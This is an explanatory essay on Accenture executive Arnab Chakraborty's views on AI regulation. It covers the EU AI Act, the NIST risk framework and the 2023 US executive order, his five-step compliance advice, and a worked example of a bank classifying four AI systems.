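# Arnab Chakraborty on AI regulation, the EU AI Act and compliance readiness

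## Who Arnab Chakraborty is and which rules he discusses

Arnab Chakraborty is a consulting executive who became Accenture's first chief responsible AI officer in May 2024. Accenture is a professional services company with clients in more than 120 countries. "Responsible AI" is the business term for the policies, tests and oversight meant to keep a company's AI fair, safe, explainable and lawful. Chakraborty speaks regularly about how governments should regulate AI and what companies should do before the rules apply to them. He discusses the European Union's AI Act, a voluntary risk framework from a US standards agency, and an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023.

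Chakraborty is not a neutral commentator, because his employer earns more when companies decide to prepare for AI regulation. When Accenture (2024) announced his appointment, it also announced more advisory work on regulation, with the EU AI Act as its example, and a paid service that monitors clients' AI systems to help them comply with changing rules. This work also gives him inside knowledge of how large companies handle AI.

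### Career and posts

Chakraborty studied mechanical engineering at the National Institute of Technology Rourkela and took an MBA at the Indian Institute of Management Mumbai, according to the editors' note to *Responsible AI*, an April 2025 interview in Leaders magazine. He joined Accenture from Hewlett-Packard in November 2012, GovConWire reported in *Arnab Chakraborty Appointed 1st Chief Responsible AI Officer at Accenture*. Over the next decade, he led data and AI work for Austria, Switzerland and Germany, then moved to the United States, set up a practice in Silicon Valley and ran the North American data and AI business, according to *Arnab Chakraborty*, a conference biography from MWC Barcelona. His background is in engineering and data consulting, and these sources mention no legal or government career.

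By October 2021, Chakraborty was North America lead for Accenture Applied Intelligence. In *A.I. can be a cornerstone of success*, written in that role, Chakraborty (2021) urged chief executives to put data at the centre of their strategy. The article discusses governance in three paragraphs near the end.

The 2024 title was new at Accenture, but the company had put commitments on responsible AI into its code of business ethics in 2017. By October 2021, Ray Eitel-Porter was its global lead for responsible AI. He assessed the draft European law for the trade body techUK in *The EU's AI Act* (Eitel-Porter, 2021). In 2022 the company began an internal programme that tracks where and why its staff use AI, rates the risk of each system, and monitors systems after launch.

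In an interview with David Cushman of the analyst firm HFS Research, Chakraborty said that Accenture's chief executive, Julie Sweet, directly sponsored his new role and that it sits inside the data and AI practice, which also builds AI for clients. He had spent the previous seven or eight months building it up as "a business focus for Accenture". That would put the start of the work in late 2023, some months before the announcement.

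He also represents Accenture at the World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting. The Forum launched an AI Governance Alliance in June 2023, and Accenture became "knowledge partner" to its working group on regulation, which has more than 110 members. The group's main product is *Governance in the Age of Generative AI* (2024), a paper for policymakers. Chakraborty signed the foreword with Cathy Li, the Forum's head of AI, data and metaverse.

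In January 2025 Accenture and the Australian telecoms company Telstra formed a joint venture in data and AI. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Accenture exec gets real on transformation*, reported that Telstra wanted to finish a five-year plan in two years, and that it had cut its data platforms from 80 to 27, with a goal of three. Chakraborty moved from Chicago to Melbourne and runs the venture with Dayle Stevens of Telstra. One biography, the Lucy Institute's *RISE AI Conference*, mistakenly calls him its chief executive. ThinkND's *AI Powered Enterprise Reinvention* lists him and Stevens as co-CEOs, and MWC Barcelona also calls him co-CEO.

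He kept the Accenture post when he took on the venture. The latest evidence that he holds both is from around spring 2026, when TM Forum, an alliance of telecoms and technology companies, listed both titles as it welcomed him to its AI and Data Mission Board. So he now helps run a large AI programme as well as advising on such programmes, which may make his views on what is practical more credible.

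### Whose words are whose

The texts that circulate under Chakraborty's name are either his own writing and remarks, documents Accenture issued as a company, or answers other people gave when he interviewed them. Only what he signed or said can count as his own view. Accenture's documents are evidence of the company's position, which he presumably shares, though he did not necessarily write them.

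Biographies most often get his contribution to the US Senate wrong. In 2023 four senators (Chuck Schumer, Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young) formed the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group. That autumn they held nine "AI Insight Forums" on themes ranging from innovation and elections to copyright and national security. The forums were discussions among invited participants, held alongside the ordinary committee hearings. The senators moderated, and colleagues and staff could attend. More than 150 experts from companies, universities, unions and civil rights groups took part in total. The third forum dealt with the workforce, and its written statements include one filed under Chakraborty's name, along with others from economists such as Daron Acemoglu.

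That link leads to Accenture's *AI Insight Forum* (2023), which is dated 1 November 2023. It is headed "Statement from Accenture", uses "we" throughout, and is mostly about jobs and retraining. The editors of Leaders wrongly date the event to 2024. Accenture's press release called Chakraborty a "member" of the forum, and GovConWire repeated the word, but the forum had no standing membership. He was a guest at one session, about six months before he had his present title.

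The podcast with Cathy Li, Accenture's *Responsible AI* (2024), also needs careful attribution because Chakraborty is the host and Li does most of the talking. He reports a survey finding that 80% of companies expect the makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build applications, to be solely responsible for reducing the risks of generative AI. Li answers that responsibility spreads once a company trains such a model on its own data. The 80% figure describes what executives believed. Chakraborty called Li's answer "brilliant", which expresses general agreement, but he didn't make the argument himself.

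The wording of his remarks differs between transcripts. Accenture also released the conversation as a video. The video's transcript, *Rethinking Responsible AI*, has him saying that companies face "just" AI obligations, where the podcast text has "adjacent" ones. He was talking about duties under cybersecurity and consumer law, so "adjacent" must be right. The HFS transcript spells his name "Chakraborti" and has no date. The page for the recording, HFS Research's *Only 2% of firms are ready to scale GenAI* (2024), gives the usual spelling and the date.

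The foreword to the World Economic Forum paper gives the views of Chakraborty and Li. The rest came out of a collaborative process, and the Forum cautions that the results do not necessarily represent its own views or those of its members and partners.

| Date | Item | Kind of source | Whose words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 October 2021 | Chakraborty in *Fortune* | Signed commentary | His own |
| 1 November 2023 | Accenture to the Senate workforce forum | Corporate statement | Accenture's |
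| 14 May 2024 | Accenture on his appointment | Press release | Accenture's, with one quotation from him |
| 16 July 2024 | HFS Research | Recorded interview | His answers |
| 20 September 2024 | Accenture podcast with Cathy Li | Company podcast | His questions and comments, Li's answers |
| 8 October 2024 | World Economic Forum paper | Policy paper | Foreword by him and Li, the rest by a working group |
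| April 2025 | Leaders | Magazine interview | His answers, with an editors' introduction |

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The law is risk-based, with stricter rules for uses of AI that could do more harm, so most duties fall on a minority of uses.

The Act bans the practices in its top tier, such as social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or character and then treating them badly in unrelated settings. The next tier is high-risk systems, which companies may sell and use if they meet heavy obligations. These systems include software that ranks job applicants and AI that serves as a safety component of a product the EU already regulates, such as a medical device. A lighter tier requires transparency, so a chatbot, for example, has to make clear to people that they are dealing with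 a machine. Everything else, such as a spam filter, faces hardly any new obligations.

A system in a listed area such as hiring can fall outside the high-risk tier if it performs only a narrow procedural task and does not profile people, but its maker must document why. Foundation models, which the Act calls general-purpose AI models, have separate rules. Their makers must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the models, and publish a summary of the training data. If training a model takes more than 10^25 computing operations, the Act presumes that it poses a "systemic risk" and also requires its maker to test it, secure it and report serious incidents.

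A company's duties depend on whether it is a provider or a deployer. Suppose a software firm sells a bank a tool that ranks job applicants. The software firm is the provider. Before the sale, it has to manage the tool's risks, check the quality of its data, write the technical documentation, build in record-keeping and a means of human oversight, and assess whether the tool conforms to the law. The bank is the deployer and has fewer duties. It has to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, monitor its performance, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is in use. But if the bank puts its own name on the tool or modifies it substantially, it becomes a provider and takes on a provider's duties.

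Under the EU AI Act's original timetable, the bans applied from 2 February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models from 2 August 2025. Most other rules, including the duties for listed high-risk uses such as hiring, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products were due a year later, on 2 August 2027. The EU has since postponed the high-risk dates.

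While the law was still a draft, Accenture expected compliance to require substantial investment, similar to what multinationals had made under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. It said so in comments to the American agency responsible for the next instrument discussed here.

### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and creates no fines or licences. Each organisation decides how much risk it will tolerate, whereas the EU AI Act sets risk categories in law.

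The framework sorts the work into four functions, called *govern*, *map*, *measure* and *manage*. Governing means setting policies and making named people accountable. The bank with the hiring tool, for example, would decide which executive answers for it. Mapping means establishing what a system is for, where it will run and whom it could affect, so the bank would write down which applicants the tool could disadvantage. Measuring means testing and tracking the risks found through mapping, perhaps by comparing shortlisting rates between groups of applicants. Managing means ranking those risks and acting on them, if necessary by switching the system off. The bank would fix the tool, restrict it or drop it. Governing continues throughout, because the other three functions depend on somebody having the authority to act.

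Accenture took part in drafting NIST's framework. Teresa Tung, then a chief technologist at the company, wrote to NIST that Accenture had responded to the agency's earlier requests for comment and joined a workshop in March 2022. Chakraborty had cited Accenture's work with NIST in his 2021 commentary as an example of working "hand in glove with regulators". "Regulators" is a loose term for NIST, which writes standards and guidance and cannot enforce the framework.

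### The 2023 executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Senate forum on the workforce. An executive order directs federal agencies and can bind private companies only through powers that Congress has already granted. This order's reporting rules relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government make demands on industry for national defence.

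Most of the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) consists of tasks with deadlines. NIST had 270 days to write a generative AI companion to its voluntary framework, along with guidelines for red-teaming (structured attempts to find a system's flaws). Agencies that oversee critical infrastructure had 90 days to assess how AI might make it more vulnerable. The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to work the NIST framework into safety guidelines for infrastructure operators, after which officials were to take steps towards making suitable parts of those guidelines compulsory. *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (Dougall and Ostrowski, 2024) lists many other tasks, including making visas easier to get for AI specialists and reporting on AI's effects on the labour market.

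Large developers had to report to the government on "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security, for instance by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. They had to disclose their training plans, how they secured the training process, who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), how they protected those weights, and the results of red-team tests. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the threshold was 10^26 operations in training, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, it was 10^23.

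Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report if a cluster could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. At that speed it would reach the 10^26 threshold in about twelve days.

The order required disclosure, but developers did not need permission to train or release a model. These reporting provisions did not apply to banks or retailers that only used AI, or to most of the other companies that Accenture advises. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

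## What he says governments should do

Chakraborty wants governments to regulate AI and companies to help them work out how to do it. He has said much less about what the rules should contain. The detailed policy positions associated with him mostly come from Accenture or from the World Economic Forum working group it supports, so a full account of the argument has to draw on their texts as well as his.

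### The case for rules

In his October 2021 commentary in Fortune, Chakraborty started from public distrust, citing Accenture research in which 88% of respondents lacked confidence in decisions based on AI. He told companies to use unbiased data and algorithms, handle personal data ethically and hold people accountable for the results. He also told them to work closely with regulators, as he said Accenture was doing with NIST, to help establish "the right legal framework". He thought this was the only way to scale the technology. He didn't say which legal framework would be right.

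Without a law, a company that tries to earn trust must pay for careful testing, even though customers can rarely tell whether it has done any and a competitor that skips testing can launch sooner. Accenture's *Comments to National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2021) lists a similar problem first among its obstacles: the incentives for rapid AI adoption outpace the incentives to manage its risks. A legal minimum would make companies that skip testing pay for it too.

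Companies also want to know the rules before they invest. A bank that spends two years building a lending system could lose much of its investment if a new law forbids the design. Accenture (2023) made this argument to the US Senate in the statement filed under Chakraborty's name. It said public distrust and government inaction would slow the growth of AI and endanger America's technological lead. It also warned that without the right rules on data, the country could spend "decades in legal battles" while other nations gave businesses the certainty they need.

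The remaining worry is the cost of applying the same rules to every AI system, since a company would have to document and test its spam filter as thoroughly as a medical device. Graded rules avoid this by putting the burden on systems likely to cause serious harm. They also let regulators, who have limited staff, concentrate on the systems that most affect people's lives.

In the Senate statement, Accenture said American competitiveness would require research spending, a skilled workforce, a national data policy, and policies that encourage innovation "while mitigating the biggest downside risks". The focus on the biggest risks is consistent with risk-based regulation, but Accenture did not propose a way to identify those risks or explain what a national data policy would contain.

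Its evidence that business would welcome rules was its own survey of senior executives, 96% of whom supported "some level of government regulation around AI". That wording covers both an executive who would accept a labelling rule for chatbots and one who wants the government to license large models, so the figure shows little more than that few of the executives surveyed rejected regulation outright. It is easy to confuse with another 96% that Chakraborty quoted to HFS Research, the share of executives who called dealing with generative AI's risks a top priority.

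### How far risk-based regulation is his own view

The clearest endorsement of risk-based rules is in Accenture's comments to NIST, dated 14 September 2021, about six weeks before the Fortune article. Paul Daugherty, then Accenture's chief technology officer, signed the covering letter. Accenture supported a risk-based approach to both standards and regulation. It wrote that a key advantage of this approach is that it "minimizes constraints on innovation" while still applying enough control where needed.

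The comments recommend "risk triage", in which an organisation decides whether a particular use of AI is low-risk or high-risk and applies a different process to each category. The decision depends on, for example, how many people the use could affect and how long the effects would last. A bank's tool for ranking job applicants would probably be high-risk, because it could affect thousands of people and a rejection can alter a career. Software that suggests meeting rooms to the bank's staff would be low-risk.

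Triage grades how a model is used as well as the model itself. Accenture argued that guidelines should also cover the business process around the model, because a biased model can be used fairly and an unbiased one unethically. It noted that Canada and the European Commission were building triage into their own frameworks.

The claim about innovation is plausible if uses are sorted correctly by risk, because most would then face few controls, but Accenture offered no evidence for it. The benefit shrinks if companies can't tell which category a system is in, since cautious companies will treat doubtful systems as high-risk and pay for controls they may not need.

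Chakraborty comes close to this position in his own remarks but does not state it. In Fortune, he praised the work with NIST but did not mention triage or graded rules. He told HFS Research that once a company knows what AI it has, it should ask "what's the level of risk associated with that AI?" This is triage, but he was advising companies about their own systems. In his interview with Leaders, he compared AI to aviation, where passengers feel secure because of the countless safety checks before take-off. That comparison is about care in general and does not address which AI systems a law should cover.

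Chakraborty does not directly endorse risk-based legislation in these remarks, though his employer, Accenture, explicitly does. Nothing in the remarks conflicts with Accenture's position, and it is reasonable to assume he shares it.

He has made no known public comment on the 2023 executive order either. Others reacted quickly, including Hadrien Pouget of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, who welcomed it on 1 November as a sign that Washington was an active partner in regulating advanced AI (Pouget (2023), in *Biden's AI Order Is Much-Needed Assurance for the EU*). Accenture's Senate statement, dated the same day, does not mention the order, but the forum was about jobs, so the omission is no evidence of what Chakraborty thought of the order.

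### Who should carry the duties

In the September 2024 podcast with Cathy Li, Chakraborty said that the EU AI Act had led executives to argue about who is mainly responsible for meeting its obligations. In that context, he reported, without endorsing it, the survey finding that 80% of companies put the whole burden on the makers of foundation models. He asked Li what companies could do in practice while the rules remained ambiguous.

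Li argued that responsibility spreads once a company trains a model on its own data. She told the Accenture podcast that foundation models are general-purpose and may be most useful after such training, so a company needs safeguards of its own. One practical reason to agree with her is that the original maker usually never sees the company's data, so it cannot test how the adapted model behaves.

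The EU AI Act also divides responsibility, and even companies that adapt nothing have duties. A bank that buys a finished tool for ranking job applicants has a deployer's duties. If it builds the tool itself on top of a foundation model, it takes on a provider's longer list of duties. It can also take on those duties by using a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants, because the change of purpose makes the system high-risk. The foundation model's maker has its own obligations in each case but never carries all of them, so the 80% were wrong about the law for high-risk uses in the EU.

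Their confusion is understandable, though. For *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (2025), Hacker, Kilian and Costas interviewed companies and civil society groups about the Act in autumn 2025. The companies said they struggled to work out who was responsible for what between the model's maker and its final user. The paper calls for clearer obligations for companies that fine-tune general-purpose models (train them further for a particular task).

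The World Economic Forum paper of 2024 explained why the division of responsibility is hard to get right. A few foundation models serve many applications. The companies building those applications know little about the training data, while the models' makers know little about what end users do. The working group advised governments to consider how much control, influence and money each party has, and whether it can remedy a harm. It also mentioned that some governments were examining whether to make companies identify where responsibility passes from one to the next.

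A year later, World Economic Forum's *Advancing Responsible AI Innovation* (2025), a guide for companies and governments with another foreword by Chakraborty and Li, returned to the problem. It recommends that governments define criteria for transferring responsibility, and argues that uncertainty about this deters companies from setting up governance at all. In the Forum's announcement of the guide, Chakraborty commented on its usefulness to business leaders, while Andrew Levy, Accenture's head of corporate and government affairs, commented on regulators (World Economic Forum's *Research reveals 9 essential plays to govern AI responsibly* (2025)).

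### The 2024 World Economic Forum paper

The foreword to the 2024 paper contains one of the few recommendations to governments that Chakraborty has signed himself. He and Li called for a "harmonized approach" to governing generative AI, so that countries can cooperate and their rules can work together, and argued that this would help spread the benefits to poorer economies. They also described the EU AI Act as a precedent for comprehensive regulation, without judging its risk tiers.

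The paper itself sets out a framework with three parts, called "harness past", "build present" and "plan future".

"Harness past" means checking existing law before writing more. Privacy, copyright, consumer protection and competition law already apply to generative AI, and they sometimes conflict. Privacy law requires a bank to collect as little personal data as possible, while money laundering rules require it to investigate its clients thoroughly. Japan, Singapore and the EU, among others, have copyright exceptions that let people copy protected works for automated analysis, and the group wanted governments to clarify whether training an AI model qualifies. A national data policy of the kind Accenture requested in 2023 might well have to settle that question.

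Under "build present", governments use tools other than regulation and involve companies, universities and civil society. They could offer tax incentives for responsible practices, favour careful developers when buying AI, or run sandboxes, supervised settings where companies can test a system before wider release. The group wanted help for small companies in particular, because they have less money to spend on showing that their systems are safe.

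"Plan future" covers training officials, watching for new capabilities, rehearsing several possible futures and reviewing the effects of rules after they come in. It also includes cooperation between countries on standards and risk classification.

This programme is more cautious than the foreword's mention of the EU AI Act might suggest. The EU wrote a new law that covers every sector, whereas the working group told governments to look first for gaps in their existing laws. Li made a similar point on the podcast, warning against extra layers of regulation where existing tools might be enough. The paper also leaves some hard choices open, such as whether to create a central AI agency. It gives arguments on both sides, with a mild preference for trying existing regulators first.

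Chakraborty's most direct comment on how governments should make these choices came in his reply to Li. He called the relationship between government and business "a give and take" in which companies have to tell policymakers what works and what doesn't. Officials need that information because companies see problems in daily use that a legislator would miss. But those companies have a stake in the outcome, and so does Accenture, which sells help with compliance. The 2025 guide says governments trying out draft rules with companies should guard against "regulatory capture", where an industry bends the rules to its own advantage.

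### Do fixed lists catch the right systems?

Many critics of the EU AI Act accept risk-based regulation but dislike how the EU has done it. In *The case of the EU AI Act*, an opinion piece written while the law was a draft, Natascha Gerlach of the Centre for Information Policy Leadership argued that a fixed list of high-risk uses catches systems that turn out to be harmless and misses dangerous ones that nobody thought to include. She wanted companies to assess each use in context and weigh its benefits as well as its risks.

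Gerlach cited an appliedAI survey of European startups in which 33–50% of respondents thought their technology could count as high-risk. The Commission had expected 5–15%. The high-risk list worried far more companies than the Commission had planned for, but the survey doesn't measure how many systems the final law covers, because the startups were predicting how a draft would apply to them.

The best reply to this objection is that case-by-case assessment lets a company grade its own system's risk, and the company saves money if it chooses the lower grade. A published list is cruder, but a small firm can read it, and so can a rejected job applicant who wants to know what protection the law offers. The final Act also deals with part of the objection by exempting narrow procedural tasks, and it allows the Commission to add uses to the list without a new law.

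That reply is only partly convincing. The companies Hacker and colleagues interviewed generally supported the risk-based approach but still found it hard to classify their systems. Some interviewees doubted that fixed categories could work well when so much harm depends on context. Accenture's triage is closer to Gerlach's method in that it has an organisation ask questions about each use. So one can support risk-based regulation, as Accenture does, without thinking the EU's list is the right way to do it.

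### "Too far and too fast"

In February 2025, Aiman Ezzat, chief executive of the French IT consulting group Capgemini, complained more broadly that Europe had gone "too far and too fast" on AI regulation, which made it harder for global companies to deploy AI there (Reuters' *Capgemini CEO says EU went 'too far' with AI rules*). Capgemini does much the same kind of work as Accenture, so Ezzat is close to the problem. He and Chakraborty agree that the lack of global standards is a problem. Ezzat called it "nightmarish" because his company has to check the rules in every country where it operates.

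The strongest answer to the objection that the Act goes too far is that Europe might otherwise have ended up with 27 national laws. The software company SAP told Hacker and colleagues that if there had to be regulation, complying with one act was easier than complying with 27. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, said the Act's clear definitions gave companies legal certainty and consumers trust, and that small firms needed both to innovate. Accenture made almost exactly this case to the Senate. But one interviewee thought that regulating AI only in Europe would be a disaster for the whole European economy.

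These are the views of a small group. The researchers held 15 interviews and a workshop with 15 participants, whom they chose for variety, so the study can't be used to estimate how common each opinion is.

The objection that regulation is moving "too fast" is harder to answer. A compliance manager at Tiplu, which also has to follow EU medical device law, said the company did not know how it would be audited because Germany had not yet named the responsible body. Several companies called the deadlines impractical. The online bank N26 estimated that about 90% of the Act's conformity assessment overlapped with requirements it already met under German banking rules. SAP preferred a single law but complained that the Act left many questions unanswered. The EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems.

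Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil rights organisation, told the researchers that many of the delays were closely linked to the companies themselves. He found it somewhat hypocritical for companies to cause delays and then cite them as grounds for reopening the law.

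## Why he tells companies to prepare before the law requires it

Chakraborty gave his fullest advice for companies to HFS Research in July 2024. He said a company should begin by creating its own standards for AI, "not waiting for the regulations to come to you", and should base them on its industry, values and code of conduct. He called this self-regulation, and thought the standards could then inform the rules that policymakers adopt.

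His interviewer, David Cushman, said companies worried that new legislation would make their early work useless. Cushman thought the danger was small, because AI laws were turning out much as people expected. A company's list of its AI systems will be useful under almost any AI law, but the company may have to redo its tests and paperwork. In Europe, for example, the technical standards for meeting the high-risk rules came late, so companies that started early had to design their tests without them. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, lists this delay in its preamble as one reason compliance had become a heavier burden than expected.

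### The five steps

Chakraborty presented his advice as five lessons from Accenture's own programme. In the first step, the company writes a policy with the standards and principles it will use to judge its AI.

The company then makes an AI inventory, a list of every AI system it builds, buys or uses, with a risk level for each. Chakraborty said that if asking what AI a company has gets five different answers, the company doesn't have a good handle on its AI.

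Before a system goes live, the company tests it for bias, explainability (whether people can understand why it produced a result) and transparency, which produces evidence of how the system behaves. He insisted that testing "cannot just be a questionnaire-based assessment". A questionnaire records only what a team believes about its system. Comparing results by age will reveal that a model rejects older applicants more often, even if the team doesn't know this and would leave it out of an honest answer.

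After launch, the company monitors the system for drift, which is a change in the incoming data or in the model's own behaviour. The data may change, for instance, when a lender expands into a new region. Monitoring produces a continuous record of performance. Chakraborty wants companies to intervene as soon as they see drift.

The last step, which he said companies often miss, is to assess the effects on the workforce, the environment, security and privacy. Accenture says its internal programme consists of governance, risk assessment, testing and monitoring, which closely match his first four steps. The programme has no separate element for the wider effects, although its principles include sustainability and privacy.

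### Starting with older AI

Cushman objected that this was a lot to ask of a company before it had any proof that generative AI was worth the money. Chakraborty suggested spreading the work out. Many of his clients still run a lot of older AI, so he told them to set up policies and risk assessments for those systems first, as Accenture had done. They could then add what generative AI requires, such as checks for confident but false answers. He called this "a lighter lift" because the policies and risk assessments would already be in place.

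Next, the company should choose its first generative AI pilots and put them through the same process. The lessons from these pilots will help it handle the hundreds of uses he expected to follow within six to twelve months.

This order suits a bank, which has used statistical models for years, better than a young company with no older AI to practise on. The extension to generative AI may also be harder than he suggested. A bank can compare a credit model's predictions with actual repayments, but a chatbot's answers can't be checked against a single number, so the bank may need new tests.

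### The business case

In April 2025 Chakraborty told Leaders that companies building in responsible AI from the start get "faster adoption, stronger trust, and fewer regulatory headaches down the line". He said this was known "with certainty" but gave no evidence in the interview.

His reasoning is plausible. He said the biggest challenge in scaling AI is often getting people to trust and adopt it, and staff are more likely to use a tool if they know someone has tested it. He had also told HFS Research that a lack of governance was one of the main reasons companies couldn't get beyond pilots. A company that finds a fault before launch can also usually fix it more cheaply than one that hears about it from a regulator.

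His comparison with aviation safety checks shows how controls can increase demand for a technology. But it is a poor argument for self-regulation, because airlines don't choose their own minimum safety standards. Passengers trust airlines partly because the law sets those standards and public authorities enforce them.

### A constructed example: a bank with four AI systems

Suppose a bank in the EU follows Chakraborty's steps. It has bought a CV-screening tool and a spam filter, built its own model for scoring consumer loan applications, and built a customer chatbot on another company's foundation model.

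The bank is the provider of the credit model, even though it will never sell the model, because a company can become a provider by developing a system for its own use, under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law. The dates below reflect the 2026 amendments. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, these postponed the duties for high-risk systems but not those for the chatbot.

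| System | Bank's role | Tier under the EU AI Act | Main duties apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV-screening tool | Deployer | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Credit-scoring model | Provider and deployer | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Customer chatbot | Provider and deployer | Transparency | 2 August 2026 |
| Spam filter | Deployer | Minimal | No specific duties |

The bank starts with its standards. It decides that no one should lose a job or a loan because of their ethnic origin, and that a named executive will answer for each of the four systems.

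It then lists its systems in an inventory and gives each a risk level, and it could easily make a legal mistake at this step. The personnel department might rate the CV tool as medium-risk because a recruiter reviews every shortlist. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system's class depends on its intended purpose, and human review does not change it. Ranking job applicants is on the high-risk list.

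The list also includes scoring people for consumer credit, but the European Commission would leave out a model that assesses only companies, or one whose main purpose is to detect financial fraud. The chatbot can explain a loan form without becoming high-risk. But if the bank fed the chatbot's conversations into the credit score, the two would probably count as one high-risk system. The inventory therefore needs one column for the legal tier and another for the bank's own rating.

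In the testing step, the bank compares how often the CV tool shortlists applicants from different groups. It examines the credit model's errors and checks whether staff can explain a refusal. Testers try to get the chatbot to give wrong answers about fees, and quickly check that the spam filter isn't hiding customers' complaints. The credit model's results will help the bank meet a provider's duties to manage risks and check data.

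Some bias tests need sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, which EU privacy law restricts. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data for these tests in exceptional cases. The European Parliament and Council extended this permission to deployers, so the bank may now be able to test the CV tool it bought, under strict safeguards. They also wanted to let providers do this work to prepare for the high-risk duties, which fits Chakraborty's advice.

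Monitoring might show that the credit model, trained when interest rates were low, now underestimates how many borrowers will default. The Act requires both providers and deployers to monitor high-risk systems, so this step meets much of the legal requirement. But fixing the model can create more legal work, because a substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment unless the provider planned and documented the change in advance, as the German technology association VDE explains. The bank should therefore describe any planned retraining in its original documentation. Chakraborty doesn't mention this when he advises companies to intervene quickly.

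Finally, the bank considers how the CV tool will change its recruiters' work, how much energy the chatbot uses, and whether an attacker could access the loan data. The security and privacy checks help it meet legal duties, but the work on jobs and energy mostly goes beyond what the Act requires of a bank.

After all five steps, the bank still has legal work to do on the credit model. It must write the technical documentation, carry out the conformity assessment and register the model in an EU database. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of hiring and credit systems do the assessment themselves, by "internal control", without an outside body. Good test records will make this easier, but the bank has to assess the model against the Act's requirements as well as its own standards. It also has to coordinate this work with existing banking law, which already sets strict rules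 for credit models (DLA Piper, 2026).

The software firm has to do the same work for the CV tool, and the bank should ask for proof before it buys. If the firm decides that the tool is exempt from the high-risk tier, it must still register the tool, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing on the amendments. The bank still has its own duties as a deployer, and his five steps specifically cover only one of them, monitoring.

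The other two systems need little more work. The transparency test should already have covered the chatbot's disclosure duty. The spam filter needs nothing specific, though the bank must take measures to support AI literacy among staff who work with any of its systems. Chakraborty mentioned training elsewhere in the interview but did not make it one of the steps.

### The nine plays of 2025

*Advancing Responsible AI Innovation*, the playbook that Accenture helped the World Economic Forum produce in September 2025, covers more ground than Chakraborty's steps. Its nine "plays" deal with:

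- long-term strategy, data governance and resilience
- leadership, risk management and transparency
- responsible design, technology and AI literacy.

The playbook includes most of what he recommended in 2024. It tells companies to adopt principles, keep an inventory and a register of risks, write tests for their own uses of AI, and monitor systems in real time. Unlike his steps, the plays have no fixed order.

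It also fills some of the gaps in the bank example. It recommends that companies train their staff, check suppliers' AI, plan for incidents, and separate the teams that deliver AI from those that provide assurance. The last of these is a little awkward for Accenture because Chakraborty's post is in the practice that builds AI for clients, though the company could still have independent checks elsewhere.

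The playbook is less critical of questionnaires than he is. One of its case studies covers the software company Workday, which uses a questionnaire to evaluate other companies' AI tools. A questionnaire is reasonable for a buyer who can't inspect a supplier's model, but the bank should still test the CV tool's results.

Each play also includes actions for governments, which his five steps do not. These include clearing up conflicts between AI law and the rules for particular industries, publishing guides that match one framework to another, and standardising incident reports. The World Economic Forum later published a separate guide for financial firms, *The AI Playbook for Financial Services*, in June 2026.

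### Did Accenture move first?

Chakraborty told HFS Research that Accenture wrote its AI policy and standards before the EU's draft law came out in April 2021, but the public evidence supports a weaker claim.

The 2017 commitments in Accenture's code of ethics came before the EU draft, but they fall well short of a set of standards for judging systems. In October 2020, Eitel-Porter (2020) argued in *Beyond the promise* that ethical principles were not enough and that businesses needed mandatory internal controls. On 30 March 2021, weeks before the draft, Accenture published advice on putting responsible AI into practice. The Japanese version, *責任あるAI* (Eitel-Porter, Corcoran and Connolly, 2021), organised it under four pillars: organisational, operational, technical and reputational. So the company was already thinking about AI governance, but neither text is an internal policy.

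Accenture's comments to NIST in September 2021 describe a framework it was already using, more than a year before NIST published its own. The comments also cite definitions from the EU draft, so they cannot show that Accenture's framework predates the draft. Accenture says its company-wide programme did not start until 2022.

Chakraborty's own timeline doesn't quite fit his claim that Accenture's internal standards predate the EU draft either. In July 2024 he said the company had started about three years earlier, which would be mid-2021, after the draft. He may have been rounding, or thinking of the programme rather than the policy. Accenture was earlier than most companies, but the claim about its standards rests on his word. Its full programme took shape after the draft was public, so it is not a clear example of a company preparing without a law to guide it.

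### Who gains from self-regulation?

Chakraborty counts influence over future rules as a benefit of self-regulation. Critics can reasonably see a risk of regulatory capture in this. For example, a lender could adopt a bias test that its own model passes easily, then recommend the test to regulators as normal industry practice.

Amlan Mohanty, who interviewed more than a dozen experts for a paper on AI self-regulation in India, reported scepticism among civil society organisations about whether it works. Some stakeholders insisted on binding rules for high-risk uses. Companies do use their influence to seek lighter duties. More than 110 EU-based businesses were among those that lobbied for a two-year pause in enforcing the EU AI Act's high-risk rules, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. Their complaint was fair, because the Commission's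 guidance was late, but they also stood to save money.

Critics could also cite the 2025 playbook, which suggests that governments assess companies' practices partly to "prevent unnecessary regulation" where enough companies already manage their risks well. In its article announcing the playbook, the World Economic Forum also called for moving beyond "compliance-driven mandates".

The best reply builds on his remark to Cathy Li that policymakers need to hear from companies what works. Mohanty lists such evidence among the aims of self-regulation, which can show officials how the market behaves and where existing rules have gaps. A bank that has tested its CV tool for two years can tell officials which tests find bias and how much they cost. Companies that waited can't provide this information, and officials can still reject the bank's conclusions.

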